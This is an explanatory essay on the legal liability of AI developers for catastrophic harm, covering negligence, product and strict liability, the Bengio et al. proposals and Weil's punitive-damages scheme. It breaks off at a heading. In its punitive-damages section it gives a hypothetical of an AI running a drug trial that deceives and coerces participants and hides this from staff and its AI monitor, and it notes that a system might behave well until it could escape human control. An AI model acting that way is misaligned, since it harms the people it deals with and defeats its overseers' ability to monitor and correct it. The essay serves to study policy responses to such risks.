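# Legal liability of AI developers for catastrophic harm: from the scientists' proposal to the laws, bills and court cases of 2023–2026

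## How liability law works and where AI stood in it before 2023

Legal liability is the obligation to answer in court for harm to someone else, usually by paying money. It became a practical question for developers of artificial intelligence (AI) in the early 2020s, when a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, began to release general-purpose models that could write text and software, answer technical questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. Frontier developers train the most capable of these models, and deployers are the businesses or people that put them to use. Researchers feared some very large harms, such as someone starting an epidemic with a model's help. Catastrophic harm usually means mass casualties or losses of hundreds of millions of dollars or more, though each law sets its own figures.

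In the United States, the victims of such an event would turn first to tort law, under which an injured person can sue whoever caused the injury. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, gives the example of a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg. Tort law applies to new technologies even if no statute mentions them, because its main rule is a general duty to take reasonable care not to hurt other people.

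### Negligence

Breaking that rule is negligence. The person who sues, the plaintiff, must prove four things: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the plaintiff suffered a kind of damage the law recognises, and the breach caused the damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of how these would apply to a frontier developer. The developer's researchers test a new model by asking it for a sophisticated computer worm. The worm exploits a weakness in the company's containment, escapes and damages millions of machines around the world.

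Duty is the easiest part to establish here. A company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract, so a hospital that never dealt with the developer could sue over its ruined computers. The duty is much narrower when the only loss is financial. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, notes that existing tort law does not generally make developers pay for the economic injuries that bad code causes. An AI-assisted attack that froze a payment system for a week, costing billions, could therefore leave many victims without a claim if it damaged no property and injured no one.

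The hospital must prove two parts of causation. First, it must show that the damage would not have happened without the breach. This requires persuading the court that proper containment would have worked, as well as showing that the model wrote the worm. Second, it must show proximate cause, a connection direct enough to justify legal responsibility. Defendants are typically liable only for kinds of injury they could reasonably have anticipated, a limit known as foreseeability.

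That leaves breach, and how much care is reasonable. Courts look at industry standards and customs, at expert opinion, and at whether the defendant violated a safety statute. The best-known general formula comes from Judge Learned Hand, and from a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with her cargo of flour. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody was on board to notice the leak. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

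B < P × L.

The barge company had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Suppose a developer could add a safeguard for $300,000, and without it there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that does $500 million of harm. The expected loss is $500 million ÷ 1,000, or $500,000. The safeguard costs less than that, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent and, if the accident happens, owes the full $500 million. If the safeguard cost $600,000, the developer could leave it out and owe nothing.

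This calculation assumes that the safeguard removes all of the risk. If it only halves the risk, it saves $250,000 in expected loss, and the test no longer requires it. The result is just as sensitive to P. If an expert put the chance at 1 in 2,000, the expected loss would also be $250,000, and the test would clear the developer. Harbour masters in 1944 had long experience of barges breaking loose, but nobody has such experience of a catastrophe that has never happened, so the two sides' experts can differ over P by far more than a factor of two. The formula may therefore settle little about rare disasters beyond what to compare.

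### Strict liability and defective products

Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took all reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives two standard cases: rubble from a neighbour's dynamite blasting, and a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off someone's hand. In the numerical example, a strictly liable developer would owe the $500 million with or without the safeguard. It would still have reason to buy the safeguard, which costs $300,000 and saves it $500,000 in expected damages. Strict liability also makes the developer pay for accidents that reasonable care fails to prevent, losses that negligence law leaves with the victims.

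American courts reserve this rule for a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities. They weigh the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, since few firms do it and the risks might prove unusually large. But they noted that courts are reluctant to add to the list and typically refuse to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control. A model that anyone can download has clearly left its developer's control, though one that runs on the developer's own servers arguably has not.

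Product liability is the other main source of strict liability. It holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for injuries that their defective products cause to buyers or third parties. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) dates its rise to the 1960s and the start of cutbacks in many states to the 1980s. The turning point came in 1965, when the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, endorsed a rule known as section 402A. Under this rule, a business that sells a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition is liable for the physical harm it causes, even if the business took "all possible care" and even if the injured user bought nothing from it. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a free law textbook, reprints the rule. Most states adopted it. In 1998 the Institute published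 a revised statement of the law that sorts defects into three kinds.

- A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the product's own intended design, such as one truck in a thousand with a badly fitted bolt.
- A *design defect* affects every unit. The foreseeable risks could have been smaller with a reasonable alternative design, and without that alternative the product is not reasonably safe.
- A *warning defect* exists where reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the seller gave none, or poor ones.

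The category of defect affects what a plaintiff must prove. Tiburicio Ledesma's new Ford pickup came apart at the rear axle and hit two parked cars in Austin, and a Texas jury awarded him $215,380 for a manufacturing defect. In 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jury whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. The court held that a malfunction alone generally does not prove a defect. A plaintiff who alleges a design defect must prove that a safer alternative design existed.

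AI models don't fit neatly into these categories. Everyone using a given model version normally gets the same model, so a dangerous answer rarely comes from a defective copy. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, concludes that such failures would probably count as design defects. The plaintiff would then have to argue about what the developer could reasonably have built instead. That is close to arguing about negligence, so strict liability offers an injured person less than its name suggests. Some courts instead ask whether the product was as safe as consumers expect, which Ramakrishnan considers arguably the only genuinely strict test for design.

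### Compensation, deterrence and regulation

Tort law mainly aims to compensate the injured and to deter harm. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. In egregious cases, courts can also punish the defendant with punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. For catastrophic harm, deterrence matters more than compensation, since no payment makes up for thousands of deaths.

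A legislature or agency can require safety tests or a licence and penalise a company that skips them before anyone is hurt, whereas a tort suit has to wait for an injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues saw some advantages in waiting. A court judges the precautions in each case on its facts, so nobody has to write rules in advance for a technology that changes every few months, and an industry finds it harder to win over many courts than one agency. Regulation and liability also reinforce each other. Breaking a safety regulation is strong evidence of negligence, while obeying one helps the defendant but does not by default give it a safe harbour (protection from liability for those who meet set conditions).

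The same three writers still preferred regulation to liability if they had to choose, and most of their reasons apply most strongly to catastrophes. Judges sometimes limit liability because it would be enormous. A firm cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of damages beyond that amount does not deter it further. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Cases take years and most settle before a judgment, so courts get few chances to work out the rules.

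Fear of negligence suits can also discourage a company from investigating a danger, because writing down what it finds creates evidence for a future plaintiff. Ramakrishnan gives this problem great weight because society relies heavily on frontier developers to discover what their own models can do. He defends negligence as the best foundation for tort law in this field, but still holds that liability alone is "in certain respects perverse" and that the country urgently needs regulation before harm occurs. A legislature could weaken the incentive not to investigate by making investigation compulsory.

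### Where such law is made

In the United States, tort law belongs mainly to the fifty states, and judges built most of it case by case. They can change it only when someone brings a suitable case. A ruling in Texas does not bind a court in California, so the same accident can lead to different results in different states. State legislatures can change the rules by statute. Congress can also change them, or override state law altogether (preemption), but only under a power that the Constitution gives it, such as the power over interstate commerce. The European Union often works through directives, which are laws that set a result for its member states to reach. Each of the 27 states must then write that result into its national law by a deadline, a step called transposition. An injured person normally sues in a national court under the national version. The EU's revised directive on product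 liability, for example, treats software as a product. *AI Product Liability* (2026), a briefing by the law firm K&L Gates, gives December 2026 as the deadline for transposing it.

### The questions AI raised

For decades, courts let software makers disclaim almost all liability for defects through the licences that users accept, as The New Republic's *Bad Code* described. According to the law scholar Bryan Choi, software failures escaped scrutiny under tort law until self-driving cars, drones and networked medical devices revived the subject, and even then there was no consensus on how the law should treat them. Scholarship on AI liability dealt mostly with narrow systems that drive a car or read a scan. A licence could protect a developer only against claims from users who had accepted it, so tort law would decide liability for catastrophic harm to third parties.

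**Is software a product?** If it is not, the strict rules for defective products do not apply, and the plaintiff must usually prove negligence. The American Law Institute's 1998 definition speaks of "tangible personal property", which fits physical goods better than software. In the sparse case law, the most common answer was no, except for software built into a physical product. Alexander (2021), on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, expected that any court revisiting that view would surprise Silicon Valley. *On Software Bugs and Legal Bugs* (Lubin, 2025) surveyed all fifty states and found widespread inconsistency, according to the abstract in the blog post *Software* (2024).

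Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argued for treating AI as a product, because a court could then examine the defect itself without reconstructing the often opaque conduct of the company behind it. Ramakrishnan is less sure, partly because product law covers only things that a business sells or distributes. It might not cover a model that is stolen, or that causes harm while its developer is still using it internally, because the model may never have been sold to anyone. The worm that escaped from a test would not be covered for the same reason.

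**Does a third person's misuse break the chain of causation?** Suppose a developer releases a model without reasonable safeguards and a criminal uses it to write the worm. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to treat the criminal's act as an "intervening cause" that frees the developer from liability only if the misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies have publicly warned of such misuse, which makes it harder for them to argue that they could not have foreseen it. Courts can still decide otherwise. Some have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such suits socially undesirable. Similarly, car dealers have no duty to check that their customers hold a driving licence.

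Developers' liability for misuse surely needs some limit. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. Hardly any court would hold the developer liable for that teaching alone. The AI researcher Andrew Ng goes much further and has argued that liability should attach to specific applications and never to the underlying model. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to excuse developers from all liability for misuse they could foresee. Even a court that agrees with Ramakrishnan will ask whether the criminal could have done the same damage without this model, or despite reasonable safeguards. If a rival's model would have served equally well, the plaintiff will have trouble proving but-for causation.

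**What does Section 230 protect?** Section 230 (*Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*) bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Congress passed it in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act, and it overrides inconsistent state tort law. A social network is therefore generally safe from suits over what its users post. The protection does not cover the service's own content. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) says the critical question is whether the service developed the content at issue. Under the statute, anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing content counts as a provider of it.

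A chatbot does not fit the situation the 1996 law was written for. Its developer can argue that the information came from the user's request or from the millions of web pages in the training data. The statute's words "in part" favour the plaintiff, since the model composes a new text that no user wrote. If the complaint is about something an AI system did, such as breaking into a network, there seems to be no publication for Section 230 to protect.

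**How can a victim prove fault in an opaque system?** Even specialists largely do not understand the internal workings of AI models, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes frontier developers' practices as often highly opaque too. The company holds the records that would show whether it tested a model properly. A plaintiff can demand them once a suit is under way, but this takes time and adds to lawyers' fees, which lowers what a settlement is worth and may deter some people from suing.

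The same difficulty led Justice Roger Traynor of California's Supreme Court to argue for strict liability in a 1944 case about a Coca-Cola bottle. He reasoned that an injured person can hardly be familiar with the manufacturing process. Negligence law offers a partial remedy, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident alone. Ramakrishnan would extend it to models that behave in a clearly flawed way, for instance by encouraging a user's suicide, and mentions a stronger version in which the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Both versions address only breach, so the plaintiff would still have to prove causation. If a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone who developed it.

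## What the scientists asked for, October 2023 to May 2024

On 24 October 2023, a group of 24 AI experts released a short paper asking governments to act on the risks of advanced AI. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* warned of large-scale crime, automated warfare and an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. Two of the experts, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Their co-authors included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Most were computer scientists, and Gillian Hadfield of Toronto was one of the few who worked on law.

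The recommendations were not new, TIME reported, and closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts that May. The list of names behind them was new. In a comment on an online forum, one co-author described the lack of industry involvement as a strength. That overstated the group's independence a little, because Pieter Abbeel was president of the robotics company Covariant, Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and Hadfield had advised OpenAI until that year.

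On 20 May 2024, the day before governments met in Seoul for an AI safety summit, the journal *Science* published Bengio et al. (2024), *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a peer-reviewed revision that added a 25th author. Liability was a small part of both versions. The University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, listed better-funded oversight bodies, stricter risk assessments and rules that tighten automatically as AI improves, but not liability.

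### How the wording changed

The scientists compared AI companies to manufacturers that release waste into rivers to cut costs. The manufacturer keeps the savings while other people bear the harm, so making it pay for the harm removes its reason to pollute. The 2023 paper covered this remedy in one sentence, and the 2024 paper kept the core of that sentence and added to it.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 |
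|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None named | "Existing liability frameworks", which regulators should clarify |
| Who answers for harm | Frontier AI "developers and owners" | The same |
| Which harms | Those that can be "reasonably foreseen and prevented" | The same, and expressly the foreseeable results of deploying a powerful system whose behaviour its developer cannot predict |
| Safety claims | No liability attached | Liability if the claims later prove false |

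**"Existing liability frameworks"** means law that already applies, such as negligence and product liability. The scientists wanted regulators to clarify what this law requires of developers, a more modest request than creating a new kind of lawsuit. Regulators in the United States do not make tort law, so they could clarify it only indirectly, by issuing safety standards for courts to consider.

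The phrase **"developers and owners"** leaves unclear who counts as an owner. It might be a company that bought the rights to a model, or a business running its own downloaded copy. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which advised the European Commission, faced a similar question in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019) when it considered who should pay if a self-driving car injures someone. The car's owner decides when and where it goes, but the company that keeps updating its software may control more of the risk. Instead of "owner", the group preferred "operator", meaning whoever controls the risk and benefits from the system. If there were two operators, it would have put strict liability on the one with more control. It had mainly vehicles, drones and delivery robots in mind. If a court applied the same test to AI models,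 a developer would often be liable for a model it runs on its own servers, but often not for one that runs on other people's computers.

**"Reasonably foreseen and prevented"** sets two conditions, and both sound like negligence. The second can be read in two ways. The more natural reading asks whether a reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm. This returns to Judge Hand's formula, under which a court must weigh the burden of precautions, including delayed or restricted release. The other reading asks whether the developer could have prevented the harm at all. Because a developer can prevent any harm from a released model by not releasing it, this reading would make developers liable for nearly every foreseeable harm, which is close to strict liability.

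### Unpredictability as a ground for liability

The 2023 wording left developers a possible defence. In the same paper, the scientists wrote that frontier systems develop unforeseen capabilities, which are sometimes discovered only well after deployment. A defence lawyer could quote this to argue that if leading experts agree nobody can foresee what a model will do, its developer could not have foreseen the harm.

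*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) gives an example of how the argument might arise. An AI agent controlling a house's appliances turns on the electric stove at night, something nearby catches fire, and the sleeping resident is burned. The developer will describe the accident in detail, as an odd sequence of decisions that no engineer could have predicted. The victim will say that software controlling a stove could obviously start a fire. Both descriptions are accurate, and the court's choice between them may decide the case.

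American courts can consider foreseeability when they decide duty, breach and proximate cause. Duty is the riskiest of these for the victim, because a judge decides it and can end the case before a jury hears it. In a 2011 survey of American case law that Abungu draws on, the law professor Jonathan Cardi found that most state courts examined the particular injury or risk when they decided whether the defendant owed a duty. Only a handful consistently asked about a general category of harm. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty question. Whether a burned resident's case reaches a jury might therefore depend on the state.

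The words added in 2024 favour the victim's description, because they require only that harm from deploying a powerful, unpredictable system be foreseeable, even if the exact behaviour that causes it is not. A developer that pleads "we could not have known what it would do" then helps to prove the case against itself, because its carelessness would lie in deploying a system it could not predict.

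A serious argument against this is that the law requires foreseeability because people cannot guard against dangers they don't know about. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) reports that many scholars consider existing liability law inadequate because AI is opaque and unpredictable. But a developer that cannot predict what its model will do at least knows that it can't, and it can limit what the model controls, release it to a few users first, or wait. According to Abungu, Herbosch himself thinks negligence law can handle such cases as long as the general category of harm was foreseeable.

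Abungu also argues from fairness that developers shouldn't escape liability because their systems are unpredictable, since they often choose designs that are more accurate and efficient but less predictable and harder to interpret. This is persuasive if a more predictable design would have worked. If none existed, the developer's choice was whether to deploy at all, and the argument depends on how much good the system does. Abungu would have judges accept, as a category, that highly autonomous agents may physically injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (pursuing goals that conflict with what people intended). Juries would still examine the details when considering breach and proximate cause.

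The European Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies had reached much the same position in 2019. Some product liability laws contain a "development risk defence", which frees a producer from liability for defects it could not have foreseen. The group wanted to withhold this defence where "it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur".

The scientists still limited liability to harm that arises "foreseeably". If an AI scheduling agent wrongly postpones a heart patient's surgery and the patient dies, the death is a foreseeable result of the scheduling failure. If the patient's brother hits a cyclist while driving to the hospital to complain, the developer would probably not be liable to the cyclist. The added words also cover only deployment, so the worm that escaped during internal testing would fall under the older, general part of the sentence.

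### Liability for safety claims that prove false

In a second request that attracted less notice, Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper asked governments to hold developers liable "if their safety claims are later falsified". The claims would come from a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The developer typically writes it before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. An independent third party reviews it, and the company's board or a regulator then takes it into account. Nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases.

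A revised preprint added the proposal that companies should have to prove that their plans would keep risks acceptably low, and the *Science* paper turned this into a full procedure. Governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, have experts and auditors check the companies' safety cases, and arrange independent tests of the models. Developers would be liable if their assurances turned out to be wrong.

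Suppose a developer claims in its safety case that its model cannot help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. It cites an experiment in which novices using the model did no better than novices using a search engine. Two years later, a novice makes such a virus with the model's help, and thousands of people die. The developer can hardly call the danger unforeseeable, since it named the danger itself. The safety case also records what the developer tested, which a victim would otherwise need years of litigation to find out. And because every frontier developer would have to produce a safety case, a company could no longer protect itself by declining to investigate.

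It is less clear what the victims would have to prove. If they only had to show that the claim was false, the claim would in effect be a guarantee. The developer would be strictly liable, but only for what it had promised, and would have to pay even if its experiment was the best anyone could have run. If the victims also had to show that the developer made the claim carelessly, the request would add little to ordinary negligence except better evidence.

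The stricter version would also give developers a reason to promise less. They could say "our tests found no sign of danger," which would still be true after a disaster, instead of "this model cannot help a novice make a virus," which a disaster could prove false. Liability for false claims therefore works only if a regulator requires definite claims and can block a release without them.

### Six questions for judging later laws

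The scientists did not draft a law, and they left many choices to legislatures. Six questions cover what they asked for and what they left open.

1. **Who is liable?** The scientists named developers and owners of frontier models, and did not mention deployers. Nor did they settle what happens with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, for instance by removing the safeguards. The developer cannot recall such a model once it is out. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2024) quoted that April, objected that liability for the makers of general-purpose tools would leave only big businesses with well-funded legal teams able to build them. He wanted governments to regulate high-risk uses instead. The scientists meant to spare "small and predictable" models from undue bureaucracy, which answers part of his objection, but a frontier model with open weights is neither.

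2. **For which harms?** The request set no minimum size, so a law limited to catastrophes would be narrower. So would one that ignored purely financial losses, which negligence law often leaves uncompensated. Ramakrishnan would have courts extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Damages are no use against the worst outcome in the paper, human extinction. For exceptionally capable future systems, the scientists wanted governments to be ready to license development and to halt it.

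3. **By what standard?** "Reasonably foreseen and prevented" points to negligence, though the scientists never used the word, and liability for false safety claims could be stricter. Others have since gone further. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, partly because the institute does not trust them to take reasonable care.

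4. **With what proof?** The scientists put the burden of proof on developers before release, when they have to satisfy a regulator. They did not say who should bear it in court after an accident. A victim could still have to prove fault and causation unaided. The European experts had offered a partial remedy: if a company failed to keep records of what its system did, or refused the victim reasonable access to them, the court would presume the missing fact against it unless the company disproved it.

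5. **At whose suit?** Both versions asked regulators to hold developers accountable, which suggests enforcement by public officials. Yet existing liability law depends mostly on injured people suing for themselves. An official may lack the staff or the political will to bring a case, and a fine may go to the treasury while the victims get nothing. A private right of action avoids both problems, but exposes developers to many more suits, including weak ones. Bengio and Hinton later supported a California bill, SB 1047, that had to settle this point.

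6. **With what money?** The scientists proposed neither a cap on damages nor compulsory insurance. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and an AI-assisted epidemic could be worse. To show how much companies could spend on training AI, the scientists themselves had noted that Google's parent, Alphabet, held $113.8 billion in cash and short-term securities at the end of 2022. That is less than a hundredth of the pandemic's cost. In 2019 the European experts had suggested compulsory insurance for severe risks that an operator probably could not cover, and compensation funds for victims with valid claims that nobody could pay. A law could follow the scientists' wording exactly and, without some such source of money, leave most victims of a catastrophe unpaid.

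## How scholars proposed to make liability deter a catastrophe, 2023–2025

A developer that cannot pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent it, and some legal scholars proposed ways to correct this.

### Why ordinary damages deter too little

If a developer worth $50 billion releases a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, society's expected loss is $1 billion. The developer can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $50 million. A $200 million safeguard that removed the risk would save society five times its cost but leave the developer $150 million worse off. A developer that cares only about money would therefore leave the safeguard out.

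This is the judgment-proof problem, and it arises under negligence as well as strict liability. The developer is plainly negligent under Judge Hand's formula, because the precaution would cost $200 million and prevent $1 billion in expected harm. But a finding of negligence cannot cost the developer more than the $50 billion it has, so it has no financial interest in whether the harm would be $1 trillion or $5 trillion.

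Insurance raises the limit a little. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk* (2024), Weil told the podcast host Daniel Filan that policies tended to top out at around $10 billion. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so such a policy would cover roughly 1,000 deaths. Courts tend to award somewhat less per death, largely because tort damages leave out what a life was worth to the person who died.

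Making more companies pay would also raise the limit. A 2025 proposal on Oxford Law Blogs would have the other frontier developers jointly cover whatever the responsible one could not, with larger shares for riskier firms. A formula could estimate riskiness from computing power and AI revenue, much as the US agency that insures bank deposits calculates what each bank owes. Developers would then have a reason to watch one another. Still, five companies worth $50 billion each could together pay only a quarter of a $1 trillion loss. Weil had similarly argued, in discussing his blog post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that holding everyone involved with a model jointly liable would raise the limit less than tenfold.

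### Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (January 2024), Weil proposed making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. They would be strictly liable for harm from advanced AI, and courts could add punitive damages after a smaller accident that might easily have been a catastrophe.

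Weil wanted strict liability because he thinks courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. If a driver hits someone with an SUV, the court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Weil expected courts to treat AI the same way. They would check whether a developer had run the usual tests, but not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understood. A developer that had run the tests would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that users could get around the safeguards.

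Ramakrishnan disputes this. In 2014 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case, Lord Reid said that a club should not play cricket at all on a ground where playing creates a substantial risk. A jury could likewise decide that a developer should not have released its model. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent; the developers said they had taken reasonable precautions. He is persuasive that negligence law can reach the decision to release a model. It is less certain how often juries will find a developer negligent when the release followed the industry's usual practice, which is the case Weil worries about.

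Strict liability would avoid that question. Weil relies on the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which covers dynamite blasting. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he argues that courts could extend it to training and deploying AI systems that nobody can predict or control, because serious danger remains however careful everyone is. In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024), the law scholar Renee Henson makes a similar argument, based on the admission by AI's creators that they do not know what their technology can do. A judge decides whether an activity qualifies. If it does, the defendant is strictly liable only for harm that comes from what makes the activity dangerous, so a tiger's owner is strictly liable for a bite but not for a visitor's fall over the empty cage.

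One company may train a model, a second adapt it and a third sell it. Weil proposed that the court determine which of them did something abnormally dangerous. He told Filan that in most states the victim could then collect full damages from any one of the liable companies, which could recover the others' shares from them.

AI fits the doctrine imperfectly. Courts rarely apply it to makers and sellers. They reason that the danger of a gun, for example, comes from its misuse rather than its sale. Under the American Law Institute's latest statement of the rule, an activity in common use cannot qualify, so a court might refuse to apply the doctrine to AI once many developers have equally dangerous models.

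Courts would also have to decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan thinks designing new pathogens clearly qualifies and sending emails efficiently clearly does not. He finds the answer much less clear for spotting weaknesses in sophisticated code, a skill that both attackers and defenders of a power grid would want. In his view, courts could draw the line only by weighing risks against justifications, as they already do in negligence cases.

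A legislature could set aside the rules about sellers and common use. It could also avoid much of the line-drawing by making liability depend on the size of the harm, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill does. But strict liability that applies only to catastrophes covers the cases in which the developer is least able to pay.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil therefore looked to smaller accidents. In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants, and hides this from the staff and from the AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the company can easily pay the $10 million in ordinary damages. But whoever deployed the system could not have known that its failure would be this limited, so Weil would add punitive damages for the risk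 of a catastrophe.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives the goal: developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. Most risky releases end without any accident, so the award in the few that reach court has to make up for the rest:

award = (chance of catastrophe × size of harm) ÷ chance of a smaller accident the developer can pay for

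If a release carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss is $100 million. If it also carries a 1-in-100 chance of a smaller, related accident, the award for that accident is $100 million ÷ 1/100, or $10 billion. The developer's expected payment is then $100 million, the same as the expected loss. A $50 billion company could afford the award and would gain from any safeguard that removed both dangers for less than $100 million.

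In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) did not divide the expected loss by the chance of the accident when he worked through the clinical trial. He assumed a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, and awarded each participant $20 million, or $2 billion in total. That total is right only if an accident of this kind was certain to happen. If its chance was 1 in 10, the company expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the total award should have been $20 billion.

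No court can hear a case after human extinction, so the scheme depends on smaller cases coming first, which Weil calls warning shots. He calculates that punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount if there are 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, but only ten times that amount if there are 10. The $10 billion example has 100 warning shots per catastrophe, and its award equals the insurance limit he gave. The developer in the first example created ten times as much risk, so with the same 1-in-100 chance of a smaller accident, it would need to face an award of $100 billion, twice what it is worth.

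Weil concedes that a system that better understands its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Warning shots may therefore be rarest for the systems that could do the most harm. If there were strong reasons to expect few warning shots, he would consider requiring approval before release, as the United States does for new drugs.

Companies might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk, for instance by training a model not to lie in drug trials without stopping it from deceiving people elsewhere. Weil proposes awarding higher damages where the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. This is sensible, but the jury would also have to estimate that reduction.

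An economic model by Chen and colleagues supports part of the idea. In the model, making companies pay more than the harm they caused in ordinary AI accidents can leave society better off, even if it hurts research and development. But when research can target extreme risks specifically, liability alone cannot produce the best outcome, and regulation that limits those risks can do better.

#### Could juries and courts do it?

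Under Weil's proposal, a jury would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen. It would hear experts from both sides and decide what the developer should have thought the risk was when it deployed the system. Weil points out that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a regulator has to make one earlier and with less information. He also thinks imprecise verdicts would be good enough, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average and random errors would cancel out.

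Even if errors in the awards were unbiased, the average payment would be too small, because a company cannot pay an award that is ten times too high but keeps the savings from one that is ten times too low. Finding independent experts may also be difficult. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of frontier developers founded many of the leading organisations that test models for dangerous capabilities, and these organisations depend on the developers for access.

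Existing law is a larger obstacle. Courts can award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil admits plaintiffs could rarely prove after an AI accident, and no precedent supports basing the amount on harm that never occurred. State courts could change both rules, but not easily for AI alone, so he considers legislation the more likely route.

A state legislature cannot remove the constitutional limit, however. Under the due process clause, courts restrict how far punitive damages may exceed ordinary damages. They have been reluctant to approve high multiples, though some precedents do. In the clinical trial example, the punitive award is 200 times the ordinary damages, and dividing by a 1-in-10 chance of the accident raises it to 2,000 times. Weil needs judges to accept that these sums measure a risk the company imposed on the public, even though the injuries in the case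 are modest.

### The case for negligence

Van der Merwe and colleagues, writing in the online journal Lawfare in May 2024, put more weight on existing law, which treats ignoring industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. A developer that skips a test its competitors run would therefore struggle to persuade a jury that it was careful. Each company that adopts a better safeguard also makes it riskier for the others to go without it.

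In lawsuits over car design, according to Ramakrishnan, courts also look at the manufacturer's own policies and its deliberate decisions about what to release. If an AI developer published a safety policy and then ignored it, the policy would help a plaintiff show that the company knew of the danger and thought its precautions were practical. A developer that followed its policy would have a better defence, though a jury could still find the policy too weak.

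*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), written for the American research institute RAND by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, is intended partly for AI developers. It explains what liability they could face if their models, or people using those models, cause large-scale harm, and how they might reduce that exposure. Under negligence law, a company lawyer can tell management that better testing may protect the firm from ruin even if an accident happens. Strict liability removes that defence, although testing still makes an accident less likely.

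Weil mainly objects that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems safe, so the industry's best practices may not be good enough. If reasonable care means only established precautions, developers have little reason to invent better ones. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that strict liability gives companies an especially clear incentive to do more than regulators require, though they think negligence can also encourage this.

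Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, instead thought it premature to rely on existing tort law while the norms of AI were still forming. Weil (2025) opposed this view in *The Case for AI Liability*. Frazier's objection applies mainly to negligence, because under strict liability courts do not need to know what careful developers normally do.

#### Which rule works better when the developer cannot pay?

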